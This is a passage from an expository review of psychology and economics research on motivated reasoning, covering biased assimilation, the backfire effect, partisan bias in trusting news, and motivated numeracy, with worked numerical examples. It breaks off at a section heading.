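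In this model, how much a person gains by believing a hypothesis matters, but merely hoping that it is true makes no difference. Someone who would be happier if the climate were stable gets that happiness in a stable world whatever they believe, so it adds the same amount to the value of accepting or rejecting climate change and cancels out. An oil executive who would give up profitable business by accepting climate change has a reason to reject it that does not cancel out. Mele's account of the chocolate lover also relied on how bad an error would be, but he did not suppose that people first work out the truth unconsciously.

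Rigoli represents reluctance to change one's mind by adding a bonus to the value of the belief a person has already expressed. Suppose the evidence warrants 50% confidence in job losses before Paul reads the institute's report and 30% afterwards, and that any belief is worth 5 to him if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. After he reads the report, believing in job losses is worth 2.9 and disbelieving in them 4.1. A bonus of more than 1.2 for sticking to what he has published would keep him believing in job losses, even though he unconsciously considers them less likely than not.

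A penalty for agreeing with a disliked source can even push someone away from the source's view. In Rigoli's example, a man who hates an acquaintance becomes more sceptical of climate change after hearing her warn about it. Researchers call this a backfire effect and disagree about how often, or whether, it happens. Rigoli says that models without motives cannot explain it, but Druckman and McGrath describe some that can. A listener who thinks a speaker knows the truth and has opposing interests may be rational to believe the opposite of what the speaker says. If Paul had thought the institute was 40% likely to be reliable and 60% likely to be a well-informed liar that gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, its report would have raised his credence in job losses from 80% to about 85%.

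Rigoli rejects the alternative of treating a wish as a biased prior, because that model predicts that people generally overestimate the chance of things they want, and reviews have found mixed evidence for this. He finds more consistent evidence that people's judgements depend on the consequences of being wrong. In one experiment, people read about a child who picked apples in an orchard where some of the fruit was deadly, and estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. They gave higher estimates if the child's father could put up a fence after hearing their judgement than if he could do nothing.

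Rigoli's model still has Little's problem if a researcher can see only which side people take as evidence comes in. With the bonus of 1.2, Paul takes the same side after any evidence as an unbiased person who started at 70% instead of 50%. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to change the consequences of error while keeping the evidence the same, as the orchard experiment did. The experiment's weakness is that participants' answers could affect whether the father built the fence, so some may have exaggerated the danger to protect the child without believing it was greater.

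## Experiments in which people judge mixed evidence

In the best-known experiment on how people judge mixed evidence, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) that each side thought better of the study that agreed with it and said it had become more convinced of its own view. Later experiments have repeatedly confirmed that people favor studies they agree with, but the reported increase in conviction was largely a product of the experiment's design.

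### The capital punishment experiment

The researchers first asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they favored the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then chose 48 students with strong, consistent answers, half of them supporters and half opponents.

Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study used a comparison of neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other used a comparison of murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain the students' ratings.

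For each study, the students first read a card giving only the result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their views. Next they read about the method, some criticisms of it and the authors' replies. They then rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained these ratings in writing, and again rated how much their views had changed.

When rating how well the studies had been done, supporters gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but they were harsher about the unwelcome one. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same pattern.

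By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. They had diverged less after reading only the results, when both sides said each study had moved them in the direction of its finding. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters said the study finding no deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favour, and opponents said the study finding deterrence had left them 0.9 points more against.

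According to Edwards and Smith (1996), Lord and colleagues' suggested explanation was that people accept arguments that suit their views at face value and scrutinise those that don't. That would fit the timing, since the details and criticisms gave students something to find fault with. Lord and colleagues concluded that research on heated questions would often "fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

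### Two problems with the design

Everyone in the experiment read the same mixed evidence. Without a comparison group that read something else, or nothing, the researchers could not know what the students would have reported if they hadn't read it. People who spend a session thinking and writing about capital punishment might feel surer of their views whatever they read. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) offer data suggesting that thinking about the topic produces the results of such experiments.

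The other problem is that the students judged how much their own views had changed, which required them to remember accurately how strongly they had felt before. A student who has just listed the faults of an unwelcome study may feel very sure that he is right and report this as a change, even if he felt just as sure when he arrived. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change.

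Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people for their opinions before and after they read the evidence and calculating the difference. According to the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao did find that a few people moved from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but this can happen without the two sides moving apart on average.

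### Repeating the experiment with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014 and reported the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). They kept the original wording except for small updates, such as newer dates for the invented studies. Like the Stanford students, 118 people read one study on each side. The table uses figures from the paper's online appendix. In the first two rows, a positive number means people rated the study that found a deterrent effect higher than the other one.

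| Average on a scale from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in how well the studies were done | 3.1 | 3.2 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Difference in how convincing they were | 3.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | 2.6 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | 1.4 | 2.8 | −1.8 | −3.5 |

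The online participants rated both studies more highly than the students had, but favoured the one that supported their own view by a similar amount. They reported nearly twice as much change in their views, perhaps because they answered by moving a slider on a screen. Anyone who analysed these answers as Lord and colleagues did would again conclude that mixed evidence polarizes people.

But the 118 were part of a larger experiment, in which Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people to read one of six pairs of reports. In one pair, both reports found that the death penalty reduces crime. In another, both found that it increases crime, and in a third, both were inconclusive. The other three pairs each combined two different findings. Participants gave their opinions on seven-point scales before the experiment and again at the end.

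Supporters and opponents of the death penalty who read one report on each side both ended up about 0.3 points surer that it deters crime than their counterparts who read two inconclusive reports. If mixed evidence polarized people, supporters would have ended up surer and opponents less sure. The result therefore gives no sign of the polarization that made the 1979 experiment famous, although the estimates are imprecise enough that the two sides could have diverged by as much as half a point, and reading two inconclusive reports is not quite the same as reading nothing.

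One-sided evidence moved both supporters and opponents of the death penalty in the direction it pointed. Reading two reports for deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point in both groups. It raised support for the death penalty itself by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents. The smaller shift among opponents is understandable, because someone who thinks executions are wrong can accept that they deter crime and still oppose them.

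Participants learned from reports they disliked as well as from those they liked. Each unwelcome report lowered supporters' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while each welcome one raised it by 0.12. Among opponents, an unwelcome report moved belief by 0.31 points and a welcome one by 0.20. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people rejected unwelcome evidence. They do not show that people gave it extra weight, however, because someone already near one end of a scale has little room to move further that way.

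The missing comparison group is the more serious of the two problems with the original design. When Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different reports, they found that even self-reported change followed the evidence. Suppose that taking part makes supporters of the death penalty say they have moved 3 points further in favour of it, whatever they read, and that each report favouring it adds half a point while each report against it subtracts half a point. Supporters who read one of each will report a change of 3 points, which looks like polarization. But those who read two reports against it will report 2 points, and those who read two in favour will report 4, so the reports still shifted their answers in the direction of the evidence.

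### Gun control, the minimum wage and taxes

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments to see whether different topics would provoke more resistance. In June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, they tested opinion on gun control among a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, some saw graphs showing the opposite, and the rest saw no graphs. The graphs had no clear effect on an index of support for particular policies. When the researchers asked about stricter gun laws in general, the graphs unfavourable to gun control reduced support by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured such laws. The other effects on this question were too small to distinguish from chance. Opinions may have been hard to change during a national debate about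 guns.

In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people each watched two videos. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos arguing for an increase wanted the federal minimum to be $1.40 an hour higher than did supporters who watched one video on each side. Supporters who watched two videos against an increase wanted it to be $1.70 lower. Opponents moved in the same directions, by 60 and 70 cents. Opinions were somewhat more spread out after one of the mixed pairs of videos than after videos with no argument in them. That could be a sign of polarization, but it would also happen if the videos moved everyone in the same direction, but some further than others.

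Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how evidence moved supporters and opponents. All but one, a very small effect on the gun policy index, were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. The published *Errata* make eight corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. They revise some participant counts and estimates, including the 0.23-point shift among opponents of the death penalty, and replace a table that showed the wrong results.

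An average can hide a few people who moved against the evidence. Guess and Coppock looked for such people by estimating the effect on each participant from characteristics such as age, party and strength of opinion, and found no statistically clear case. They accept that people might react differently in a bitter argument with an opponent than when reading a calm summary alone. Outside experiments, people can also avoid unwelcome evidence.

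In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from a larger collection of experiments that arguments and facts usually change the views of people on opposite sides in the same direction and by similar amounts. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul that proposed a single income tax rate. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support for the proposal by 1.13 points among Republicans recruited online and 0.54 among Democrats. The effects were about half as large among journalists, lawyers and others who worked in or near policymaking.

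These shifts rarely bring the two sides together. Coppock puts a typical effect at about five percentage points, and only a third to a half of it remains after ten days. If both sides move by the same amount in the same direction, the gap between them stays the same. Coppock makes an exception for messages about which party supports a policy, since these can push members of opposing parties apart.

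### The backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, which they called the backfire effect. They had given students mock news articles, some of which contained a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to believe that it did. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”* points out that only about 130 students took part and a quarter of them were conservative, so the finding rested on roughly 30 people, not all of whom had read the correction.

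Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected misleading statements by politicians from both main American parties on 52 issues, and none of the corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An earlier draft, covering 8,100 people and 36 issues, had found one backfire, again on Iraq's weapons, but it disappeared when the researchers used simpler wording (Poynter, 2016).

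The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen other papers that failed to find the effect, some of them by Nyhan and Reifler. A few results point the other way. Guess and Coppock cite an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting a vaccine myth made people who already distrusted vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a later experiment on the flu vaccine found the same. But someone can accept that a particular fear is unfounded and still become more reluctant to vaccinate, so a correction can have this effect without strengthening the false belief.

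Guess and Coppock suggest that backfire became so widely accepted because experiments that find it are easier to present as discoveries than experiments that don't. Finding a group that moves against the evidence is surprising and shows that backfire happens, while finding no such group doesn't rule out that a few individuals moved that way. The evidence now suggests that backfire is uncommon and that fear of it is a poor reason to withhold a correction.

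### How large the bias in ratings is

The other result from 1979, that people think better of evidence they agree with, has held up much better. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with 18,815 Americans in total, in which people judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. Some experiments varied a study's findings, as Lord and colleagues had done. Others varied who was involved, for example by telling some people that Democrats in Congress supported a welfare policy and others that Republicans did.

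The average correlation between how congenial the information was and how favourably people judged it was modest, at r = .245, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If two comparable groups each saw one version, a random person from the congenial group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time. The correlation was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet when Ditto and colleagues surveyed visitors to a psychology website, Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse.

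The results suggest that the true effect ranges from almost nothing in some settings to about .49 in others. The original capital punishment experiment produced the second-largest effect of the 51, at .643, perhaps because Lord and colleagues had chosen only people with strong views. Unpublished experiments averaged .139, about half the figure for published ones, so the typical effect may be smaller than .245. The finding that liberals and conservatives are equally biased applies only to this kind of judgement, and does not show that they are equally accurate or equally good at choosing what to read.

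### Whether people with different priors should give different ratings

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that the experiments might not show bias, because people may reasonably use their prior beliefs to judge new information. If so, people with different priors should rate the same study differently. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

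Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that they had chosen experiments with this problem in mind. They included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, such as the quality of a study. They left out those that measured only what people believed afterwards, because prior beliefs ought to affect later ones. They also repeated Kahan's point that people who judge evidence only by whether it fits their beliefs cannot correct their mistakes.

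That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection. Paul and Ruth, the economists in the earlier example, trusted the institute equally before it reported, but afterwards Ruth was right to trust it more than Paul did. A psychologist who then asked them to rate its work might have recorded Ruth's higher rating as bias. Varying only the result does not remove the problem, because the result is itself evidence about the institute's reliability.

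This defence is weaker when people know more about how a study was done, because they have less to infer from its result. In the capital punishment experiments, participants read a description of the methods, although they could not check the data for mistakes. The defence is strongest when people know little. Ditto and colleagues accept that someone judging an unfamiliar policy may sensibly rely on a party she trusts. This could explain the largest effect in their collection, which came from the experiment on welfare policies. But experiments that changed the content of the information produced nearly the same average effect (.236) as those that changed its source (.251), so reliance on trusted parties cannot explain the whole pattern.

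Ditto and colleagues' best examples are judgements about things people can see for themselves. In one experiment, people watched a video of a protest and were more likely to think it met the legal definition of intimidation if they opposed its cause. They also say that people were more willing to accept an ambiguous mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it favoured their own candidate, but the effect for that experiment in their meta-analysis is only .041, which is indistinguishable from zero.

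They also described this sort of result to 401 people and asked whether it showed bias. When the example was rating a study's methods more highly because its results supported one's politics, 98% said yes. People evidently disapprove of the habit, but that cannot show whether the raters reasoned badly. The ratings alone cannot show this either, because, as Little proved for beliefs, a wish and a different prior can produce the same responses.

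People's ratings of a study do not show whether it changed their minds. Coppock argues that researchers have often mistaken dislike of a message for resistance to it. A reader may think a study is badly done and still take it as weak evidence for its conclusion. In the 2014 experiment, supporters of the death penalty rated the study against deterrence far below the one in favour, but reports against deterrence still made them less confident that executions deter crime.

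## Experiments that separate motive from prior belief

A motive and a prior belief can lead people to the same answers, so separating them requires controlling one or the other. Michael Thaler measured each person's prior and tailored the evidence to it. Tyler Hubeny and colleagues randomly assigned people a new loyalty. Andrew Little and Salvatore Nunnari varied when people learned which conclusion would suit them. Thaler and Hubeny's team both found that motive mattered. Little and Nunnari found no sign of an effect of motive when people learned which party supported a policy, but clear signs when people had to argue for a side.

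### A message that should change nothing

Economists had already given people partly reliable news about themselves, such as how they had done on a test, to see whether they responded more to good news than to bad. Thaler lists three such experiments that found this difference and five that did not. People generally respond too little to this sort of news, whether good or bad, which can hide a small effect of motive. He therefore looked for a message to which an unbiased person would not respond at all.

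Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked people factual questions with numerical answers. One question gave the US rate of murders and manslaughters in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people and asked for the 2016 rate. Participants gave their median belief, the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A message then told them either that the answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated how likely it was that the message came from True News. More accurate answers at both stages improved their chance of winning $10.

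Suppose a Republican guesses 50, and the message says the answer is higher. True News would send that message if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. By her own account, each has a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should trust the source exactly as much as before. The same is true if the message says the answer is lower.

This works only because the message refers to her own guess. Suppose it had compared the true rate with a fixed number, such as 45, and she was 70% sure the rate was higher. If she initially thought the two sources equally likely, she would be right to conclude that a message saying "higher" had a 70% chance of coming from True News. A Democrat who was only 30% sure that the rate was above 45 would be right to put that chance at 30%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they would look like partisans trusting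 whatever suited them.

The design also rules out some ordinary errors. A person who gives evidence half the weight it deserves will still treat "higher" and "lower" alike, because neither message deserves any weight. In the earlier formula, only the motive term can still make a difference.

### What people trusted

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed his attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two main American parties. On average they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News if it suited their party than if it did not. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample, was 0.6 points. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics he tried, which included climate change, gun laws, refugees and crime, and racial discrimination in hiring. It was larger among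 people with a stronger party preference. A year later, Thaler registered his predictions, repeated the experiment with new participants, and got similar results.

He also asked a few neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Trust in welcome political messages was about four points higher than trust in messages on these questions, and trust in unwelcome ones was about five points lower, so people erred in both directions.

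The nine-point error can add up over many messages because both halves of it favor the answer a person prefers. Suppose that a Republican who starts with 50% credence in "higher", the answer she prefers, puts the chance that the source is True News at 54.5% after reading "higher" and 45.5% after reading "lower". If she thinks that "higher" is probably true or that "lower" is probably false, she should conclude that the answer is probably higher. Either message therefore raises her credence in that answer from 50% to 54.5%, or odds of 1.2 to 1. If the same thing happened with ten separate messages, her odds would reach about 6 to 1, a credence of 86%, although she had learned nothing.

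Thaler asked half of the participants for a second guess, though he did not test a long series of messages. Participants were more likely to follow a message if it suited their party. They were also more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the average guess than toward it, so the messages tended to push opinions apart.

People also trusted false messages more than true ones, by 6.0 points. If someone's guess is too high, True News says that the answer is lower and Fake News says that it is higher. People who guess too high on a political question often want the answer to be high, so they favor the false message, which reinforces their mistake. On neutral questions, participants did not trust false messages more. On political ones, a gap of 3.4 points remained after Thaler accounted for whether each message suited the person's party. He takes a person's errors to be a clue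 to wishes that their party does not reveal.

### Was the guess their real opinion?

All of this depends on the first guess being the person's true median, and a small error would be enough to make unbiased reasoning look motivated. Suppose people hurried and gave a guess that was slightly too neutral, so that they thought there was a 54.5% chance of the answer lying further in the direction their party would like. Unbiased reasoning would then produce a gap of nine points.

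Thaler considers whether the second screen makes people think again and reach a more partisan opinion than their first. He replies that participants spent about as long on unwelcome messages as on welcome ones (14.8 and 14.6 seconds), so they did not seem to think harder about good news. But these similar times don't rule out the possibility, because people could reconsider for equally long after either message and reach the same, more partisan opinion. This seems the most serious doubt about the experiment, though one would still have to explain why reconsidering would make people more partisan.

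He has stronger replies to other objections. If cautious participants had shaded their guesses towards the answers they expected from others, they would have been right to trust messages that pushed them away from those answers, but they would have done this on neutral questions too, and they did not. If participants had been cheering for their party rather than reporting what they thought, they would already have done so in their first guess and had no reason to move further in the same direction in their second. People who misunderstood Fake News as a source that answers at random should still have trusted "higher" and "lower" equally.

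### Counting good news twice

Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, controlled for priors differently, by giving a comparison group the same priors about something nobody cared about. Participants took a short intelligence test, estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half, and then received two reports on whether they had. Each report had a two-thirds chance of being right, but there was a 50% chance that the second was a copy of the first. When the two agreed, participants had to judge whether the second was a copy.

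Someone who is 50% sure of being in the top half should put the chance that one report is a copy of the other at 64%, whether both are flattering or both are unflattering. Someone who is 70% sure should say 62% if both are flattering and 67% if both are unflattering, because she expects flattering reports and would not be much surprised to get two separate ones. A researcher who compared only the 62% and the 67% would wrongly conclude that she was biased in favour of good news.

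The comparison group therefore did the same task about a ball drawn from a box, with the chances matched to each person's confidence about the test. These participants treated the two kinds of report alike. Participants who received reports about their own intelligence rated the chance that two agreeing reports were independent about four percentage points higher when the reports were flattering. The effect was too small to make them measurably more confident about their scores. Still, researchers face the same temptation whenever several studies use the same data. An economist may notice that two papers rely on the same survey only if she dislikes the result, and otherwise count them as two confirmations.

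### Team Spain and Team Greece

In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) created new group loyalties rather than using participants' existing party loyalties, as Thaler had. Their two experiments included 1,411 American adults in total. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes the procedure. Participants took a sham personality test that appeared to assign them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the assignment was random. They then judged whether a series of statements were true or false. Some statements were favorable to Spain, such as one saying that it had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others were favorable to Greece.

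Because people were randomly assigned to the two teams, both teams should have known the same amount about the two countries. Democrats and Republicans, by contrast, read different news and may accept different claims simply because of what they have read.

To analyse the answers, the researchers used signal detection theory, a method that separates two reasons for calling a statement true. Truth sensitivity is how well a person tells true statements from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how convincing a statement has to seem before the person accepts it. If H is the share of true statements that a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, the usual formulas are:

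sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table shows how this would work for an imaginary member of Team Spain.

| Statements | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering Spain | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
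| Flattering Greece | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

She tells true from false equally well in both rows, but she accepts statements that flatter Spain 20 percentage points more often. If instead she simply knew more about Spain, she might accept 80% of the true statements that flattered it and only 20% of the false ones, which would give her a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of 0 for those statements.

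Hubeny and colleagues found the pattern in the table. People had a lower threshold for statements that suited their team than for those that did not, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

A lower threshold for accepting some claims can reflect prior belief rather than motive, and it is the right policy for anyone with good reason to think that such claims are usually true. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged real political headlines. They were readier to accept headlines that fitted their ideology, but were about equally good at telling true from false whether or not the headlines fitted. They may have wanted the headlines to be true, or they may have believed from experience that their side is usually right. The sham test excludes the second explanation because being placed in Team Spain gives people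 no information about Nobel prizes.

The experiment does not rule out that people were playing along. Someone who has just joined a team may assume they are supposed to back it, and may call a doubtful statement true without believing it. The experiment is also better evidence that a very slight loyalty can shift people's answers than of how much a lifelong loyalty shifts them.

### When order matters

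Little and Nunnari object that messages like Thaler's are unlike anything people meet in politics. Real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they do not report whether the truth lies above or below the reader's own guess. But with realistic arguments nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio, so a researcher cannot say how much an unbiased reader should change their belief.

Their solution was to compare readers who got the same information in different orders. Order does not matter under Bayes' rule, even if one piece of information changes the meaning of another. An argument for a new voting system may mean more to a reader who knows that politicians she trusts support it, but she can take their support into account whether she learns of it before or after reading the argument.

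Someone who wants a particular conclusion to be true may not be so even-handed. A Democrat who knows that Democrats support a measure may skim an argument against it, but she has no reason to skim if she reads the argument before learning who supports the measure. Once she has skimmed it, she may not make the effort to go back and read it fairly. So her party's endorsement should affect her more if she learns of it before she reads the argument.

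The researchers tested this on 1,500 Democrats and Republicans, using six recent US state ballot measures, including a 2024 Colorado proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting. All six had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some people two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and others the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure. At the start and end of the experiment, they said how likely they would be to vote for it.

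Many of the results looked like partisan bias. People's support for a measure was about 12 percentage points higher when they saw that their own party, rather than the other party, supported it. That was more than twice the effect of reading an argument for the measure instead of one against it. Participants also rated arguments that fitted their initial opinion about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. But the endorsement had no larger effect when it came first. If anything, its effect was 0.78 points smaller (standard error 0.92), so an increase of more than about one point is unlikely. Participants also did not remember arguments that suited their party any better.

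In a second experiment with another 1,500 people, the researchers left out the parties and randomly assigned each participant to write an argument for or against each of three of the measures. Participants could win a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than another participant's. Before writing, they read four short pieces of information. For some measures they learned their side before reading, and for others only afterwards.

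| Effect on support for the measure, in percentage points | Learned after the other information | Learned before it |
|---|---|---|
| Own party supports the measure, rather than the other party | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Having to argue for the measure, rather than against it | 7.1 | 11.8 |

Arguing for a side changed people's opinions even when they learned which side it was only after reading the information. Knowing the side before reading added 4.7 points to the change (standard error 1.3). People's estimates of how many others would support the measure showed the same pattern, at about half the size.

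Little and Nunnari asked for participants' opinions after every piece of information, so they could see when the extra gap appeared. About half of it appeared while people who knew their side were reading. They were also more likely to use a convenient piece of information in their argument than people who had read it without knowing their side. These analyses are only suggestive, because the researchers chose them after seeing the data. Memory explains little of the effect. People who knew their side remembered convenient information only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance.

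The order effect does not quite prove that anyone reasoned badly. Someone who knows she will have to defend a measure looks for points in its favour as she reads, and may think of some that the researchers never gave her. These may be good reasons, as with Paul's search for flaws in reports he disliked, provided she allows for the points against the measure that she did not look for. Little and Nunnari cite an experiment by Yunhao Zhang and David Rand that supports this reading. Paying people to attend to certain information had an effect similar to giving them a position to argue.

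### Plaintiffs, defendants and debaters

Economists had found the same order effect in bargaining thirty years earlier. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and three colleagues had pairs of people play the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Each pair read the same case materials and tried to agree on a settlement. Pairs who knew their roles when they read the materials failed to settle more often than pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

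In these experiments, people who played the plaintiff tended to expect a higher award from the judge than those who played the defendant, and to think a higher settlement fair. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that this bias comes from evaluating information selectively and causes negotiations to fail. They also found it outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. That evidence is a weaker test of motive, because the negotiators were not randomly assigned to sides and may have said whatever helped their case.

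Competitive debating comes closer to a natural experiment, because debaters do not choose which side to defend. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele ran field experiments at two international debating competitions and found that debaters' beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue, even though debaters have so much practice at arguing both sides of a question.

In an experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele found support for von Hippel and Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves to persuade others. After taking a difficult test, some participants learned that they could earn money by convincing other people that they had done well. These participants privately became more confident of their performance than those who had no such prospect. Participants whom the researchers had made more confident were also more persuasive.

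Little and Nunnari mention one experiment that did not find the order effect. It studied people's willingness to avoid carbon emissions when choosing what to consume. They suggest that the effect may have been absent because participants were deciding what to buy rather than arguing for a position.

### Belonging to a party and arguing for it

Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than most researchers believe, and that arguing may be a bigger cause of it than partisanship. This at first seems hard to reconcile with Thaler's result, since his participants argued with nobody and still trusted whatever suited their party.

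Part of the answer is that the two experiments would detect different things. Thaler's participants knew from the start which answer they would like, and his measure detects that kind of standing wish. Little and Nunnari's measure detects only a wish that changes how people treat the next thing they read. If a Democrat shifts her final verdict towards whatever Democrats support by the same amount regardless of how she reached it, the order of information will make no difference. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that their design would miss a motive that acts only on people's priors, and doubt that any design could detect it. The 12-point effect of endorsements may therefore include some wishful thinking as well as reasonable trust in politicians who share one's values.

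The topics also differed, in that Thaler asked about subjects the parties had fought over for years, while Little and Nunnari needed measures that weren't associated with either party. Few people probably cared much whether their party was right about voting rules in another state. But weak feelings cannot be the whole explanation, because hardly anyone probably cared about Team Greece before joining it. It may matter more that the statements in that experiment were about the team itself, so accepting them directly flattered its members. Accepting an argument about ranked-choice voting does not flatter Democrats in the same way.

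The comparison between party and argument is also less clean than either experiment on its own. Participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. Besides arguing, those in the second experiment read four pieces of information instead of one and had to produce something with a bonus attached. Little and Nunnari point out that outside the laboratory the two causes usually occur together, since people mostly argue for what their party wants.

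They also suggest that research on political bias has focused on the wrong people. Most of it studies ordinary voters, who spend little time defending their opinions, rather than the politicians, activists and staff who do it for a living. This is plausible but untested, since neither of their experiments sampled such people. Coppock's finding that people in and around policymaking were harder to persuade is consistent with it, but those people may already have known more about the subject. The suggestion also applies to scholars. An economist who agrees to write a reply to a new study before reading it is in much the same position as the participants who learned their side first.

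## Whether ability, self-knowledge and intellectual humility protect people from bias

Intelligence helps people reach the right answer, even when they dislike it, but it does not reliably reduce the difference between how they treat welcome and unwelcome evidence. Looking inward for signs of bias seems to help little. People who describe themselves as intellectually humble tend to handle evidence somewhat better, although their descriptions may not match their behaviour.

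### Numerate people and the handgun table

The best-known evidence that ability can make bias worse comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then asked them to interpret a small table of invented results. For some people, the table showed whether patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. For others, it showed whether crime rose or fell in cities that did or did not ban people from carrying concealed handguns. One version had these figures:

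| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The table favours the ban, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one. As *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* explains, the reader has to compare these fractions. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would wrongly make the ban look harmful. Among cities with a ban, crime rose in about three times as many as it fell in, and it also rose in more cities with a ban than without one. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so their table counted against the ban.

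The more numerate participants did substantially better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, people were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics, and this gap was widest among the most numerate, because numeracy helped only when the right answer was welcome.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively. Suppose a numerate supporter of gun control sees 223 next to 75. She dislikes the obvious conclusion, works out the percentages and discovers that it is wrong. If the headings are swapped, she likes the obvious conclusion and stops there. Checking the arithmetic only when she dislikes the conclusion is an example of the uneven search for flaws that Kelly defended. A less numerate supporter is likely to keep her first impression in both cases.

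They also argued that such bias can serve a person's interests. One citizen's opinion about climate change makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but an opinion that offends her friends and colleagues could make them stop trusting her. If so, teaching people more science would not end such disputes, because the people who learned the most would be the best at defending their own side. Few factual questions become signs of group loyalty, however. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

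### Larger and broader retests

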